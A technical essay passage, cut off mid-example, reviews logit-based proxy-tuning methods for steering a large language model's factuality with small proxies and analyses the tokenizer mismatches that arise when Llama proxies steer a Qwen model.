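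The hybrid was more factual than the small tuned model because it contained a much larger base model, so the 70% doesn't support factual steering. The small pair supplied the manner of a chat assistant. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small untuned model puts much of its probability on a year, though the question asks for a place. The small tuned model favours places but can't identify the right city. The ratio of their probabilities is higher for places than for years, and the large base model's probabilities favour the correct city among the places.

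Zheng's target, Qwen3-8B, has probably already learned to answer questions in the expected form. A pair that passes on only this skill would add little, so the two Llama proxies have to contribute something else.

The grading was also rough. Mitchell and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human annotators on whether each of 100 answers contained any factual error, and the two agreed on only 61. They then examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. If that rate holds for all the disagreements, GPT-4 was right at most 91% of the time and the annotators at most 70%, and both figures are lower if the two were wrong about any of the answers they agreed on.

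### Proxy-tuning on Llama 2

Liu and colleagues tested the same arithmetic on standard benchmarks. They steered the 70B base model with the difference between Llama 2 7B Chat and its untuned version, and compared the result with Meta's 70B chat model. The table gives percentages, and higher is better except for toxic replies.

| Test | 70B base | 7B chat alone | 70B base, steered | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
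| Following open-ended instructions, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| School arithmetic problems | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic replies | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers both true and informative | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

On average, steering closed 88% of the gap between the 70B base model and the 70B chat model. The base model's starting score is very low because, without examples, it often fails to answer a question at all. By the same calculation, the 7B chat model on its own closes about 76% of the gap, so the steered 70B model improves on it by much less than "88%" suggests. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, steering covers only 27% of the distance from the 7B chat model to the 70B chat model.

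The last row is surprising because steering beat direct tuning on truthfulness. Of the steered model's written answers, 92.3% were true, compared with 85.8% for the 70B chat model and 60.0% for the base model. Its answers were informative 92.8% of the time, one percentage point less than the chat model's. The steered model's lead in truthfulness over the chat model amounts to about 53 of 817 questions. The steered 13B model was also more truthful than the 13B chat model, by a smaller margin (90.5% against 87.3%).

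Liu and colleagues suggest that steering may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages. Tuning can damage knowledge, as the experiments on unfamiliar facts showed. But if lost knowledge were the main reason, the 70B chat model should also do worse on the multiple-choice version, where it leads by 9 points. A difference in how the two models phrase and hedge their answers seems at least as likely an explanation.

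When Liu and colleagues steered the 13B model on TruthfulQA, the ten words that gained the most probability included "There" (as in "There is no scientific"), "common" ("is a common myth"), "several" ("depending on several factors") and "provide" ("I cannot provide"). These words appear in phrases that reject a false premise, hedge or decline to answer. This fits the earlier finding that raising α made answers steadily more truthful, while the share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4.

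However, the analysis counted only words that appeared at least 100 times in the answers, and the name of a particular city or singer seldom appears that often in answers to 817 different questions. The analysis therefore shows that the pair passes on a cautious manner, but not whether it also passes on facts.

A second analysis used worked arithmetic. In equations such as "16 − 3 = 13", steering raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 before the equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 after it, where only one answer is correct. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that tuning contributes more to reasoning than to facts. They may be right, but the base model may already have assigned higher probabilities to the tokens after the equals sign, which would leave less room for an increase.

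### Trivia and code

Trivia questions are a better test of facts. Liu and colleagues tuned a 7B model on 88,000 trivia questions with answers, then used the difference between its outputs and those of its untuned version to steer larger base models. They did the same with a 7B model that had extra training on code. The code scores below are the percentage of problems that the model solved at least once in ten attempts.

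| Test | 7B tuned, alone | 13B steered | 13B tuned directly | 70B steered | 70B tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 55.8 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| CodexEval (short Python functions) | 68.9 | 65.7 | 78.6 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| DS-1000 (data-science problems) | 53.6 | 42.8 | 56.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

The steered 70B model answered trivia almost as well as a 70B model tuned for the task, and 6.9 points better than the 7B model that guided it. This is good evidence that a small pair can help without having the answers stored. The pair steers the large model toward replying with a short name in the right format, and the name itself comes from the large model. At 13B, the steered model does no better than the small one, presumably because a 13B model doesn't store many more answers than a 7B one.

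In three of the four comparisons on code, however, the small code model did better alone than when it steered a larger base model. Liu and colleagues explain this with the regrouped formula, which adds the difference between the large and small base models to the small tuned model. A larger base adds general knowledge of the world, which is of little use to a model already specialised in code.

Together, the two results suggest that steering works well when the large model has the knowledge and the small pair supplies the tendency to use it. When the small model has most of the relevant knowledge, it may be better to use the small model alone. The first case is the one that matters for a 1B factual proxy, which has little knowledge.

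### When only the large model knows the fact

In this example, the question is where a minor poet was born, and the correct answer is Ghent. The target model saw this answer in training and gives it a logit of 4, compared with 3 for the more obvious guess, Paris, and 1 for Lyon. Neither proxy has learned anything about the poet, so the effect of steering depends on how the two proxies guess. The logits and offsets are invented, and α is 1.

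| How the hallucination-prone proxy differs from the factual one | Offset for Ghent, Paris, Lyon | Ghent | Paris | Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It guesses in the same way | 0, 0, 0 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| It is keener on the obvious city | 0, −1.5, 0 | 88.3% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| It is keener on less obvious cities | −1.5, 0, −1.5 | 37.1% | 61.1% | 1.8% |

In the first row, the offset is zero and the target's knowledge is unchanged. The Yo-Yo Ma example also belongs in this row, because the small models differ on years and places but provide no useful information about which place is correct.

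The second row shows the best outcome. The hallucination-prone proxy has learned to give the answer that sounds right, so subtracting its predictions removes the main false answer competing with the true one in the target model. Steering helps even though neither small model has information about the poet. TruthfulQA gives credit for avoiding false answers that sound right.

In the third row, steering turns a correct answer into a false one. The hallucination-prone proxy may have learned from its training set that false answers avoid the famous city, because falsifying a true answer means replacing the correct name with another. Steve Jobs's invented birthplaces and the conference moved from Bangkok to Singapore are examples. A model without information about the poet treats Ghent as another unlikely replacement, so the offset makes it less likely, along with Lyon.

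The offset favours Paris by 1.5, which outweighs the target's lead of 1 for Ghent. Rare facts most need help but are the easiest to lose, because their lead is often small, while well-known facts usually have a lead large enough to withstand the offset. A plausibility cut-off doesn't prevent this, because Paris is a plausible candidate.

### Steering a model away from what it knows

*CSKS* (continuously steering knowledge sensitivity) is closer to Zheng's design than proxy-tuning is, because it tunes both small models, in opposite directions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* to control how much a model relies on a supplied document that contradicts its memory. They trained one small model to follow the document and another to answer from memory, each on 7,568 examples. They then used the difference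 between the two models' outputs, multiplied by α, to steer Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, with small models of 8B and 7B parameters from the same families.

The test used questions that the target model had answered correctly from memory, along with documents written to support a different answer. The model had to choose between the two answers, and the document's answer counted as correct. The maximum score is 100, and harder conflicts get more weight.

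| Version | Llama 3, MuSiQue | Qwen2.5, MuSiQue | Llama 3, PopQA | Qwen2.5, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 38.1 | 42.6 | 34.3 | 43.6 |
| A prompt instead of steering | 53.1 | 52.3 | 57.1 | 54.6 |
| Subtracting the untuned small model | 54.0 | 72.5 | 54.1 | 71.8 |
| Subtracting the oppositely tuned model | 66.7 | 89.3 | 66.2 | 92.2 |

The last two rows compare the two designs directly. In every column, subtracting a model tuned the opposite way scored 12 to 20 points higher than subtracting an untuned one. This is the best evidence so far that the second tuned model is worth training. Part of the gain may come only from larger offsets, since two models tuned in opposite directions differ more from each other at the same α. Raising α with the untuned model might recover some of the difference. For Llama 3, subtracting the untuned model did no better than a prompt.

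The control also worked in reverse. At α = −2, the score fell by 15.9 points for Llama and 32.8 for Qwen, meaning the models relied more on memory. In another test on real disagreements, such as facts that have changed over time, the steered Qwen model's accuracy rose steadily as α went from −2 to 2.

In the main test, the "correct" answer is one that Wang and colleagues altered to conflict with the true answer, which the target model could already give. A high score therefore means that the model replaced true answers with altered ones. This is the desired behaviour for someone who wants a model to use updated documents. For factual steering it is a warning, because it shows that a pair of 7B models can override a 72B model on facts that the larger model can recall.

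Wang and colleagues also measured the side effects on eight tasks from MMLU, a set of exam questions that come without a source document. Qwen2.5 72B averaged 86.5% without steering, 85.2% at α = 1 and 83.1% at α = 2. At the higher strength, its score on the humanities tasks fell from 79.0% to 74.9%. The pair carried no useful information about these questions, so the losses show roughly how much an irrelevant offset lowers accuracy. The loss is modest at α = 1, at least for proxies from the target's own family.

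With the 72B Qwen target, 0.5B proxies had only a slight effect, 1.5B proxies had a strong one, and 3B proxies matched 7B ones. This is encouraging for Zheng's 1B models, although they fall between 0.5B and 1.5B, where the effect changes most. Following a document is also simpler to learn than telling true statements from false ones, because a small model can detect that a document supports an answer even if it can't tell whether the answer is right.

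### Passing on a way of reasoning

Proxy-tuning's results come from Llama 2 models, which could do little arithmetic. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to newer models and a harder task. Its method, *ThinkLogit*, takes the logits of a 1.5B model trained to write out long chains of reasoning, subtracts those of the 1.5B model it was trained from, and adds the difference to the logits of Qwen2.5 32B.

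Steering raised the target model's average over six tests of mathematics, science and coding from 35.0% to 42.5%, which is also higher than the small reasoning model's own score of 33.1%. This closed 45% of the gap to a 32B model tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples, and 30% of the gap to one tuned on 800,000. On one polynomial problem, the small model answered 100 and the target answered 55. The steered model abandoned a failing approach, started again and reached the right answer, 15.

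To check whether the gain came only from longer answers, Zhang and colleagues made the unsteered target keep writing by inserting "Wait" where it would have stopped. Its answers got longer and often repeated the same conclusion, but they were no more accurate. With steering, the target commonly used words associated with backtracking and checking, which it almost never used by itself. The pair evidently passed on this habit, which makes better use of the target's existing abilities.

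This is harder than changing tone because the habit has to last over thousands of tokens, but it still isn't factual recall. Of the six tests, the closest to factual recall is a set of 198 difficult science questions. The larger model's score on it rose from 36.9% to 41.8%, even though the small model scored only 28.9%. Better reasoning could explain the entire increase.

A target model that has already had similar training gains less from steering. When Zhang and colleagues steered a 32B reasoning model with a small model that had a further round of training, the larger model's scores on two sets of competition problems rose from 45.8% to 47.5% and from 35.0% to 37.9%. This is closer to Zheng's case, where a small pair is used to improve a model that its developer has already tuned extensively.

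In a second version, they also tried to fit the small model to its target. They collected problems that only one of the two models solved correctly and trained the small model to prefer the correct solution. The average score rose only to 43.5%. All the training problems were mathematical, and the coding score fell from 54.1% to 52.4%.

The effect of steering depended on how the small model was trained. On one set of competition problems, the unsteered target scored 57.2%. Training the small model on disagreements where either model was right raised the score to 63.7%. Using only the disagreements where the small model was right gave 57.2%, and using only those where the target was right gave 51.9%. Training the small model to imitate the target's correct solutions gave 44.7%, which is 12.5 points below the unsteered score. The offset is useful because the small model does something the target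 doesn't, and training that makes the two alike can remove that difference. A factual proxy trained on answers the target wrote would run the same risk.

### One strength for every question

A fixed α applies the pair equally to questions it can help with and questions it knows nothing about. The table of guesses about the poet suggests that this can't be ideal. Azim, Rahman and Mohammed (2026), in *Adaptive Weighted Proxy Tuning*, tried choosing the strength for each input, in models that write captions for images. Their formula has three weights:

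steered logits = w₁z + w₂z⁺ − w₃z⁻

A small network looks at the image and predicts all three before the caption begins. The added delay is about 0.03 seconds per image.

Giving the two small models separate weights changes more than the strength of the steering. When w₂ and w₃ are equal, whatever the small models share cancels out. At w₂ = 0.7 and w₃ = 0.3, 40% of it remains, including the shared gaps in their knowledge. This may do no harm in captioning medical scans, because the tuned small model handles radiology vocabulary better than the large general one, but it would bring back a problem in factual questions that the subtraction was meant to solve.

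On a collection of medical images, ordinary proxy-tuning of a Qwen2.5 vision model scored 0.02 on CIDEr, which compares the wording of a caption with reference captions. The best fixed weights scored 0.09 and the per-image weights 0.11, so most of the improvement came from choosing better fixed weights, and the rest from adapting them to each image. The adaptive weights' lead on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, is doubtful. Azim and colleagues compare 0.76 for the best fixed weights with 0.79 for the adaptive ones, but elsewhere they report both 0.76 and 0.80 for what appears to be the same adaptive model on the same images.

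Removing the subtracted model and choosing the other weights again halved the CIDEr score on a set of everyday photographs, from 0.68 to 0.34. The subtracted model's role fits the other studies, but the way the network learns its weight is strange. Azim and colleagues set the target weights in proportion to how well each of the three models captions the image on its own, so the subtracted model gets a larger weight when its own caption is good.

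The network can use visible differences between images, such as those between a fracture and a street scene. It is less clear how a steering program could detect that a pair of 1B models lacks information about a minor poet. It could use the proxies' own uncertainty, but that signal may be unreliable because a hallucination-prone proxy has learned to produce confident-sounding answers.

### What a shared family supplies

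The formula requires only that the models share a vocabulary. Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both note this, but nearly all their experiments use proxies from the target's own family. Models from the same family have matching tokenisers, and using them has two further advantages that the formula doesn't require.

Models in the same family are usually trained on much of the same text, so a small model is likely to share some of its larger relative's tendencies and errors. The untuned small model can then reasonably stand in for the untuned large one, as the borrowed reward assumes. A hallucination-prone proxy from the same family is also more likely to make the target's mistakes. The advantage of using the same family is plausible but hard to isolate, because changing the family usually changes many other things too.

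The other is the scale of the logits. The same tuning may move one family's logits further than another's, so a given α doesn't always steer equally hard. α = 1 is a reasonable first guess within a family, but there is no particular reason to prefer it across families, where an operator should expect to adjust it.

A small pair can also improve models from other families. Zhang and colleagues used their 1.5B Qwen pair to steer models from Meta, the Allen Institute for AI and LG, after matching the vocabularies. With α kept at 1, accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose for all three, by as much as 25.9 points for LG's EXAONE 3.5 32B. Wang and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 with Llama proxies on one dataset and Qwen proxies on the other. At α = 1, its scores rose from 51.2 to 76.3 and from 56.6 to 90.9, though the model only had to choose between two answers and the offset affected at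 most five tokens.

A small pair can evidently pass on a way of reasoning or a preference for documents to a larger model from a different family. Both are general habits that don't depend much on which facts were in a model's training data. Factual errors may depend on those facts more, because the false answers a Llama model is prone to give can differ from those of a Qwen model.

DSCC-HS gives up all of these advantages because it steers a Qwen model with Llama proxies. The software has to match Llama tokens to Qwen tokens before it can apply the Llama offset to Qwen3-8B.

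## Applying the offset to a different vocabulary

Adding one model's logits to another's only makes sense if both sets of logits refer to the same tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore require the small models in proxy-tuning to share the target's vocabulary, although they may come from another family. Their one exception was GPT-3.5, whose vocabulary differs from that of the Llama 2 pair that steered it. The mismatch caused no trouble because only the answer letters A to D mattered, and these are easy to match by hand. For other mismatches, they suggest borrowing from *twist decoding*, an earlier method in which different models guide each other's text generation.

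DSCC-HS can't get by with four letters, because its Llama proxies steer a Qwen model through whole biographies.

### The shared-token rule

Zheng steers only the tokens that both vocabularies contain. For each token i in the target's vocabulary, the offset is

ĝᵢ = z⁺ᵢ − z⁻ᵢ if the proxies' vocabulary also contains i

ĝᵢ = 0 if it does not

The software adds ĝ to the target's logits and applies softmax as usual. The printed formula uses one index for both vocabularies. A programmer who took that literally would match tokens by number instead of by text, and would add one token's offset to a different token.

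Llama 3.2's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026, *X-Token*), and Qwen3's has 151,669 (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). The best count of their overlap is for the earlier Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, which share 109,566 tokens (Timor, Mamou and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies*).

That count should hold almost exactly for the newer pair. Llama 3.1 and 3.2 have vocabularies of the same size. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) lists 151,643 ordinary tokens and 3 control tokens. Qwen's current documentation gives the same number of ordinary tokens, so Qwen3's extra entries are probably control tokens. By these figures, Qwen3 contains 85% of Llama's tokens, and Llama contains 72% of Qwen3's. At every step, the rule leaves about 42,000 of Qwen3's tokens unsteered and discards about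 18,700 of each proxy's logits.

The overlap is large partly because the two tokenisers work in much the same way. Qwen's developers started from OpenAI's published token list and added words from Chinese and other languages (*Qwen Technical Report*, 2023). The rules for first splitting text into pieces differ between Qwen2 and Llama 3 only in how they treat digits, according to a code note by the developers of llama.cpp, a program for running models locally (*unicode : add custom Qwen2 regex handler to fix segfault on long input*).

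In running text the match is better than 72%, since most of the unshared tokens are rare. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 on answers to maths and coding problems. About 94% of the Llama tokens and 86% of the Qwen tokens lined up one to one, meaning that one token from each model covered exactly the same text. Where the tokens lined up, the shared vocabulary held about 99% or more of both models' probability on average.

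So the rule loses little on ordinary words. This may be why steering across families worked for habits such as checking one's reasoning, which a model expresses in words like "wait" and "however". The remaining mismatches are a bigger problem for factual steering, because many of them involve numbers and uncommon names.

### Why an offset of zero is not neutral

If the offset is computed from raw logits, setting it to zero for tokens the proxies don't have can skew the large model's probabilities. A constant cancels in softmax only when it is added to every token's logit. For example, adding 3 to all the factual proxy's logits doesn't change its own probabilities, but it raises the offset of every shared token by 3 and leaves the offset of every unshared token at zero.

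Suppose the true answer is an unshared token with a logit of 5 in the target, and the false answer is a shared token with a logit of 4. The proxies correctly give the false answer an offset of −1.

| | True token (unshared) | False token (shared) |
|---|---|---|
| Target's logit | 5 | 4 |
| Offset | 0 | −1 |
| Steered logit | 5 | 3 |
| Offset after adding 3 to all the factual proxy's logits | 0 | +2 |
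| Steered logit after adding 3 | 5 | 6 |

The true answer scores 5 against 3 for the false one in the first case, and 5 against 6 in the second. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of the true answer would fall from 88% to 27%, although neither proxy's predictions have changed.

Training doesn't control this constant. Ordinary fine-tuning depends only on probabilities, so the hallucination-prone proxy's logits can all drift up or down together, by different amounts at different positions in the text. The factual proxy is trained with Zheng's loss, which compares raw logits. If the code used the opposite sign from the printed one, training would reward such a drift, and the shared-token rule would pass it on to Qwen.

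A downward shift would favour the unshared tokens instead. Many of these are presumably Chinese words that Qwen's developers added, so a large enough shift could make an English answer switch to Chinese. Zheng doesn't report the average size of the offset, so readers can't tell whether any of this happened in DSCC-HS.

### What log probabilities fix

The remedy is to subtract log probabilities instead of raw logits:

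ĝᵢ = log p⁺(i) − log p⁻(i) for shared tokens, and 0 for the rest

Adding 3 to every logit of the factual proxy no longer changes the offset. If the factual proxy gives the false token a probability of 11% and the hallucination-prone proxy gives it 30%, the offset is log(0.11 / 0.30), or about −1. Normalizing the logits this way takes roughly one extra line of code. It would make no difference with matching vocabularies, which may be why the older methods didn't need it.

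An offset of zero then means that the target treats the token as if both proxies had assigned it the same probability. This is a convention, since the proxies assign no probability to a token outside their vocabulary. It is a sensible one because the average of p⁺ / p⁻, weighted by the hallucination-prone proxy's probabilities, is exactly 1, so an unshared token gets the average ratio.

The software can compute each proxy's probabilities over its whole vocabulary, or drop the unshared tokens first and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Hou and colleagues rescale over the shared tokens when they train one model on another's predictions, and Timor and colleagues do much the same for their draft models.

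Rescaling each proxy's probabilities over the shared tokens makes little difference when both proxies put 99% of their probability on those tokens, but it matters when a proxy's most likely token is unshared. Suppose the factual proxy puts only 10% of its probability on shared tokens at some position and the hallucination-prone proxy puts 60% there. Computing the offset over the whole vocabulary then lowers the scores of the shared tokens by about 1.8 (log 6) overall relative to the unshared ones, even though the best next token for the target may be a shared one. Rescaling removes this shift, so it seems the better default for steering.

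Neither version can recover a preference that the proxies express only through unshared tokens.

### How each tokeniser writes a year

Llama 3's tokeniser splits numbers from the left into groups of up to three digits, as the pattern in PyTorch's *TikTokenTokenizer* shows, while Qwen's splits them into single digits. The year 1955 therefore becomes "195" and "5" for Llama, and "1", "9", "5" and "5" for Qwen. Both vocabularies contain the ten single digits, but Sreenivas and colleagues found that none of Llama's 1,100 two- and three-digit numerals has a match in Qwen3.

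Suppose the true year is 1955, Qwen leans towards 1965, and the proxies can tell the two apart. The factual proxy gives "195" a probability of 60% and "196" 10%, and the hallucination-prone proxy gives the reverse. (The probabilities are invented.) With a common vocabulary, steering at α = 1 would multiply the odds of 1955 against 1965 by 36. Under the shared-token rule, this happens instead:

| Qwen has written | Qwen needs next | The Llama proxies expect | What reaches Qwen |
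|---|---|---|---|
| "in " | 1 | 195 or 196 | Nothing about the year |
| "in 1" | 9 | The end of the number | Mostly noise |
| "in 19" | 5 or 6 | The end of the number | Mostly noise |
| "in 195" | 5 | A final digit | The proxies' real preference |

The proxies' offsets for "195" and "196" distinguish the 1950s from the 1960s, but Qwen's vocabulary lacks both tokens, so the rule discards these offsets. Llama does have a token "1", but in its training text that token is a complete number, as in "1 May", or the last digit of a longer one, so its offset at the start of a year has little to do with 1955.

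Qwen generates the decade digit after "in 19", which the proxies process as a complete two-digit number. In Llama's training text, a digit almost never follows the token "19", because the tokeniser would have joined the two, so both proxies assign most of their probability to a space or a full stop. Steering works properly again only at the last digit. This pair could therefore correct 1956 to 1955, but it has little chance of correcting 1965 to 1955.

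Compact dates are worse. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of 27 October 1606 written as 10271606. Llama 3 splits it into "102", "716" and "06", so the middle token joins the second digit of the day to the first two digits of the year. Qwen again uses one token per digit.

A model can also do worse when it has to *read* numbers split into unfamiliar tokens. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) built an exact calculator into small language models. IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, which normally uses tokens of one to three digits, solved 41 of 60 school arithmetic problems without the calculator. When the calculator wrote its results one digit per token, Granite solved only 22, even though the calculator's numbers were exact in 18 of the 19 problems behind the drop. Writing the results in groups of up to three digits brought the score back to 42. Qwen 3.5 4B, which normally uses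 one digit per token, showed no drop. The sample is small, but the effect is large and the control is good.

Steering software can avoid most of that damage by converting the answer back into text at every step and running Llama's tokeniser on it. The proxies then receive a finished 1955 as "195" and "5". This takes some extra work, because the last token changes from "1" to "19" to "195" as Qwen writes, and part of the proxies' caches must be replaced each time. Zheng describes all three models as processing the same context but doesn't explain how the software converts it. Passing each of Qwen's digits to the proxies as the matching Llama token would be simpler, but it would recreate the conditions that hurt Granite.

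Sreenivas and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the digit mismatch between these two families matters. They trained Llama 3.2 1B to imitate the token probabilities of larger models with different tokenisers. One existing method compares shared tokens directly and pairs unshared ones by rank. The table gives Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on school arithmetic.

| Training of Llama 3.2 1B | Accuracy |
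|---|---|
| More training on the same text, no teacher | 10.25% |
| Qwen3 4B as teacher, shared/unshared split | 2.56% |
| Qwen3 4B as teacher, with "201" linked to "2", "0", "1" | 15.54% |
| Phi-4-mini as teacher, shared/unshared split | 16.50% |

With Qwen as the teacher, the split made the student perform much worse than it did without a teacher. The same split worked well with Phi-4-mini, whose vocabulary includes Llama's longer numerals. Part of the paper's explanation resembles the problem with the constant, since raising the logits of shared tokens lowers the probabilities of unshared ones through softmax. *CSD* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after finding numerals among the most frequent unmatched tokens for its own Qwen–Llama pair.

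DSCC-HS should fail less badly than this. The experiment changed the student's weights, and the student needed to write the numerals that weren't shared. In DSCC-HS, the target is the Qwen model, which can still write every number because all its digits are shared. Steering is more likely to do nothing useful for dates and quantities, and occasionally disturb them.

### Names in pieces

Tokenizers also split the same text differently. Sreenivas and colleagues give an example in which the beginning of a Greek word is one token for Llama 3.2 and five for Qwen3. In *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026), the difference is reversed for a full stop with a closing bracket, which is one token for Qwen and two for Llama.

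For names this can reverse the steering. Recall the minor poet who was born in Ghent, and suppose that Llama writes "Ghent" as one token while Qwen writes "Gh" and then "ent". Suppose also that Llama has a token "Gh", which it needs for rarer names such as Ghirlandaio. (The split and the probabilities are invented.)

| Llama token | Factual proxy | Hallucination-prone proxy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
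| Ghent | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Gh | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5 |

The factual proxy gives the token "Ghent" four times the probability that the hallucination-prone proxy does. Qwen has no such token, so the rule ignores that row. The rule does match "Gh", and halves its probability relative to a token with a ratio of 1. Steering therefore makes the true answer, Ghent, less likely, even though the proxies favour it.

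In Qwen, the "Gh" token begins Ghent and everything else that starts with those letters, but in Llama it begins only the names that have no token of their own. Matching tokens by text can't detect this difference, so a token can count as shared in every overlap figure while its offset concerns the wrong words. Using log probabilities doesn't help either, because both rows of the table are already normalised.

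Once Qwen has written "Gh", the proxies have to continue from the middle of what would be one of their own tokens. Llama was trained on many examples of "Ghent" as a single token but almost none of "Gh" followed by "ent", so both proxies may give "ent" a very low probability. Training did little to refine these small probabilities, so their ratio could be 3 or a third for reasons unrelated to what the proxies learned about the poet.

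Comparing whole words would solve this in principle. This is easy for a finished text, because the log probabilities of "1", "2" and "0" add up to the log probability of writing "120" in that way, and software can compare this sum with the log probability of the other model's single token. Steering is much harder because it needs scores for every possible continuation before anything is written. Timor and colleagues counted 14 ways to build "hello" from Qwen2's tokens. Computing the word's exact probability over all of them would take 16 forward passes of the small model, and the count grows exponentially with the length of the word. Methods that convert both models to bytes handle this better.

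A simpler option is to switch steering off wherever the two tokenisers disagree about the boundaries. Hou and colleagues have indirect evidence for this. They added a training signal for the stretches where tokens didn't line up, comparing each model's total log probability for the stretch. In all 18 settings they tried, accuracy was 0.27 to 1.20 points lower than without that signal. Switching steering off at these places would leave many dates and names unsteered, but the shared-token rule already does this implicitly for much of that text.

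### Ending a turn and starting one

Every chat model has special tokens that mark where a turn begins and ends, and these tokens are specific to its model family. Qwen's documentation page *核心概念* (Key Concepts) lists one marker for the start of a turn and another for the end. Llama's end-of-turn marker has a different name. The two families' end-of-document markers also differ, by a couple of underscores, so text matching misses them too.

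The end-of-turn marker gets an offset of zero unless someone pairs the markers by hand. It is probably the most important unshared token, because every answer needs it. With raw logits, a constant of 3 in favour of the shared tokens would make Qwen less likely to stop. At a point where it would have ended its answer 50% of the time, it would now do so about 5% of the time. A negative constant would cut answers short.

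Zheng's steered biography of Steve Jobs is about twice as long as the unsteered one, which is what a positive constant would produce. One biography is very weak evidence, and the steered answer may be longer for better reasons.

With log probabilities, leaving the end marker unmatched has the accidental benefit that steering barely changes the target's odds of stopping. In the earlier example, where the proxies gave the marker probabilities of 10% and 1%, steering multiplied those odds by 11. If the marker is unshared, the factor is only 1.1, or exactly 1 after rescaling over the shared tokens. Leaving the marker unmatched may therefore be the right choice for a method meant to change facts and not length, as long as the constant has been removed.

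Chat templates need more care because Qwen and Llama format conversations differently. Qwen puts the speaker's role straight after its start marker and uses no special token at the beginning of the text. Llama begins with such a token and puts the role between two markers. If the software sent Qwen's formatted conversation to the Llama proxies, their tokeniser would probably split the unfamiliar markers into punctuation and letters. Zheng's statement that the models process an identical context can therefore only sensibly mean that they receive the same question and the same answer so far, each in the model's own template.

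When an operator turns off Qwen3's thinking mode, the template inserts an empty thinking block before the answer, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes. Llama 3.2 has no such block. The software should remove the empty block before passing the text to the proxies, or they will start every answer from an opening they were not trained on.

### Checking a pair of tokenisers

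There is no accepted threshold for a safe pair, but these checks are cheap and most of them need no training.

1. Look for a small model with the target's own tokeniser. For Qwen3-8B there are two, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and either would have spared Zheng all of the problems above. The family name is no guarantee, though. Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 share 131,612 tokens according to *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026), which is 49% of all the tokens found in either. The figure for Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 is 64%.

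2. Compare the digit rules before counting anything else. Despite their low overlap, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 both write one digit per token, and so does the newer Qwen3.8, as *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash uses groups of up to three, which makes it a more promising target for Llama proxies if the groups start from the left.

3. Run both tokenisers on a few hundred true answers of the kind the system will give, and count how often they agree on the boundaries of names, dates and quantities. A figure for all words can look excellent while most of the dates fail. Sreenivas and colleagues sort tokens into classes such as single digits, longer numerals and punctuation. For Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, they found a match for every single digit and every ordinary punctuation mark, and for no longer numeral.

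4. Look at the shared tokens that begin names in the target's vocabulary, and check whether the proxies would write those names with the same tokens. This catches cases like "Gh", which a count of shared tokens misses.

5. Add 3 to every logit of the factual proxy and generate the answers again, always taking the most probable token. If any answer changes (beyond the odd rounding difference), the software is using raw logits with unequal vocabularies.

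6. Steer with two identical copies of one proxy, both given the same prompt. The answers should match the unsteered target's exactly. Zheng's puzzling result for round 0 is the kind of error this would expose.

7. Convert text to tokens and back with each tokeniser. Timor and colleagues found that some widely used tokenisers don't return the original text, for instance because they merge repeated spaces or strip accents. An accent lost from a name changes what the proxies read for the rest of the answer.

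8. Print exactly what each model receives, including its template, and compare the lengths of steered and unsteered answers. A large change in length suggests a problem with the end marker or the constant, and it makes any factuality score hard to interpret.

A pair of models that fails to transfer corrections to digits and names may still transfer a cautious tone or a habit of checking. Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 look like such a pair. Correcting dates with them would require comparing units smaller than tokens.

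## Combining models with different tokenisers byte by byte

Computers store text as *bytes*, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character typically takes three. Every token in every vocabulary stands for a sequence of bytes. If software converts each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte, all the models have the same 256 candidates, and the steering formula works without a shared vocabulary.

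*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) showed that converting a model's token probabilities to byte probabilities can preserve its behaviour. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2026), Hayase, Liu and colleagues made the conversion more efficient and used it for proxy-tuning. Their program, ByteSampler, needs no training.

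### Why adding up tokens is not enough

At the start of a new token, the probability that the next byte is, say, "5" is the sum of the probabilities of all tokens that begin with "5".

Suppose a question asks for a birth year in two digits. The true answer is 55, and the false one is 65. The target's vocabulary has only single characters. The proxies' vocabulary also has 55 and 65 as single tokens, and their tokeniser uses these wherever it can. (All the probabilities are invented.)

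| First token | Factual proxy | Hallucination-prone proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 60% | 20% |
| 65 | 20% | 60% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 10% | 10% |
| Total for byte "5" | 70% | 30% |
| Total for byte "6" | 30% | 70% |

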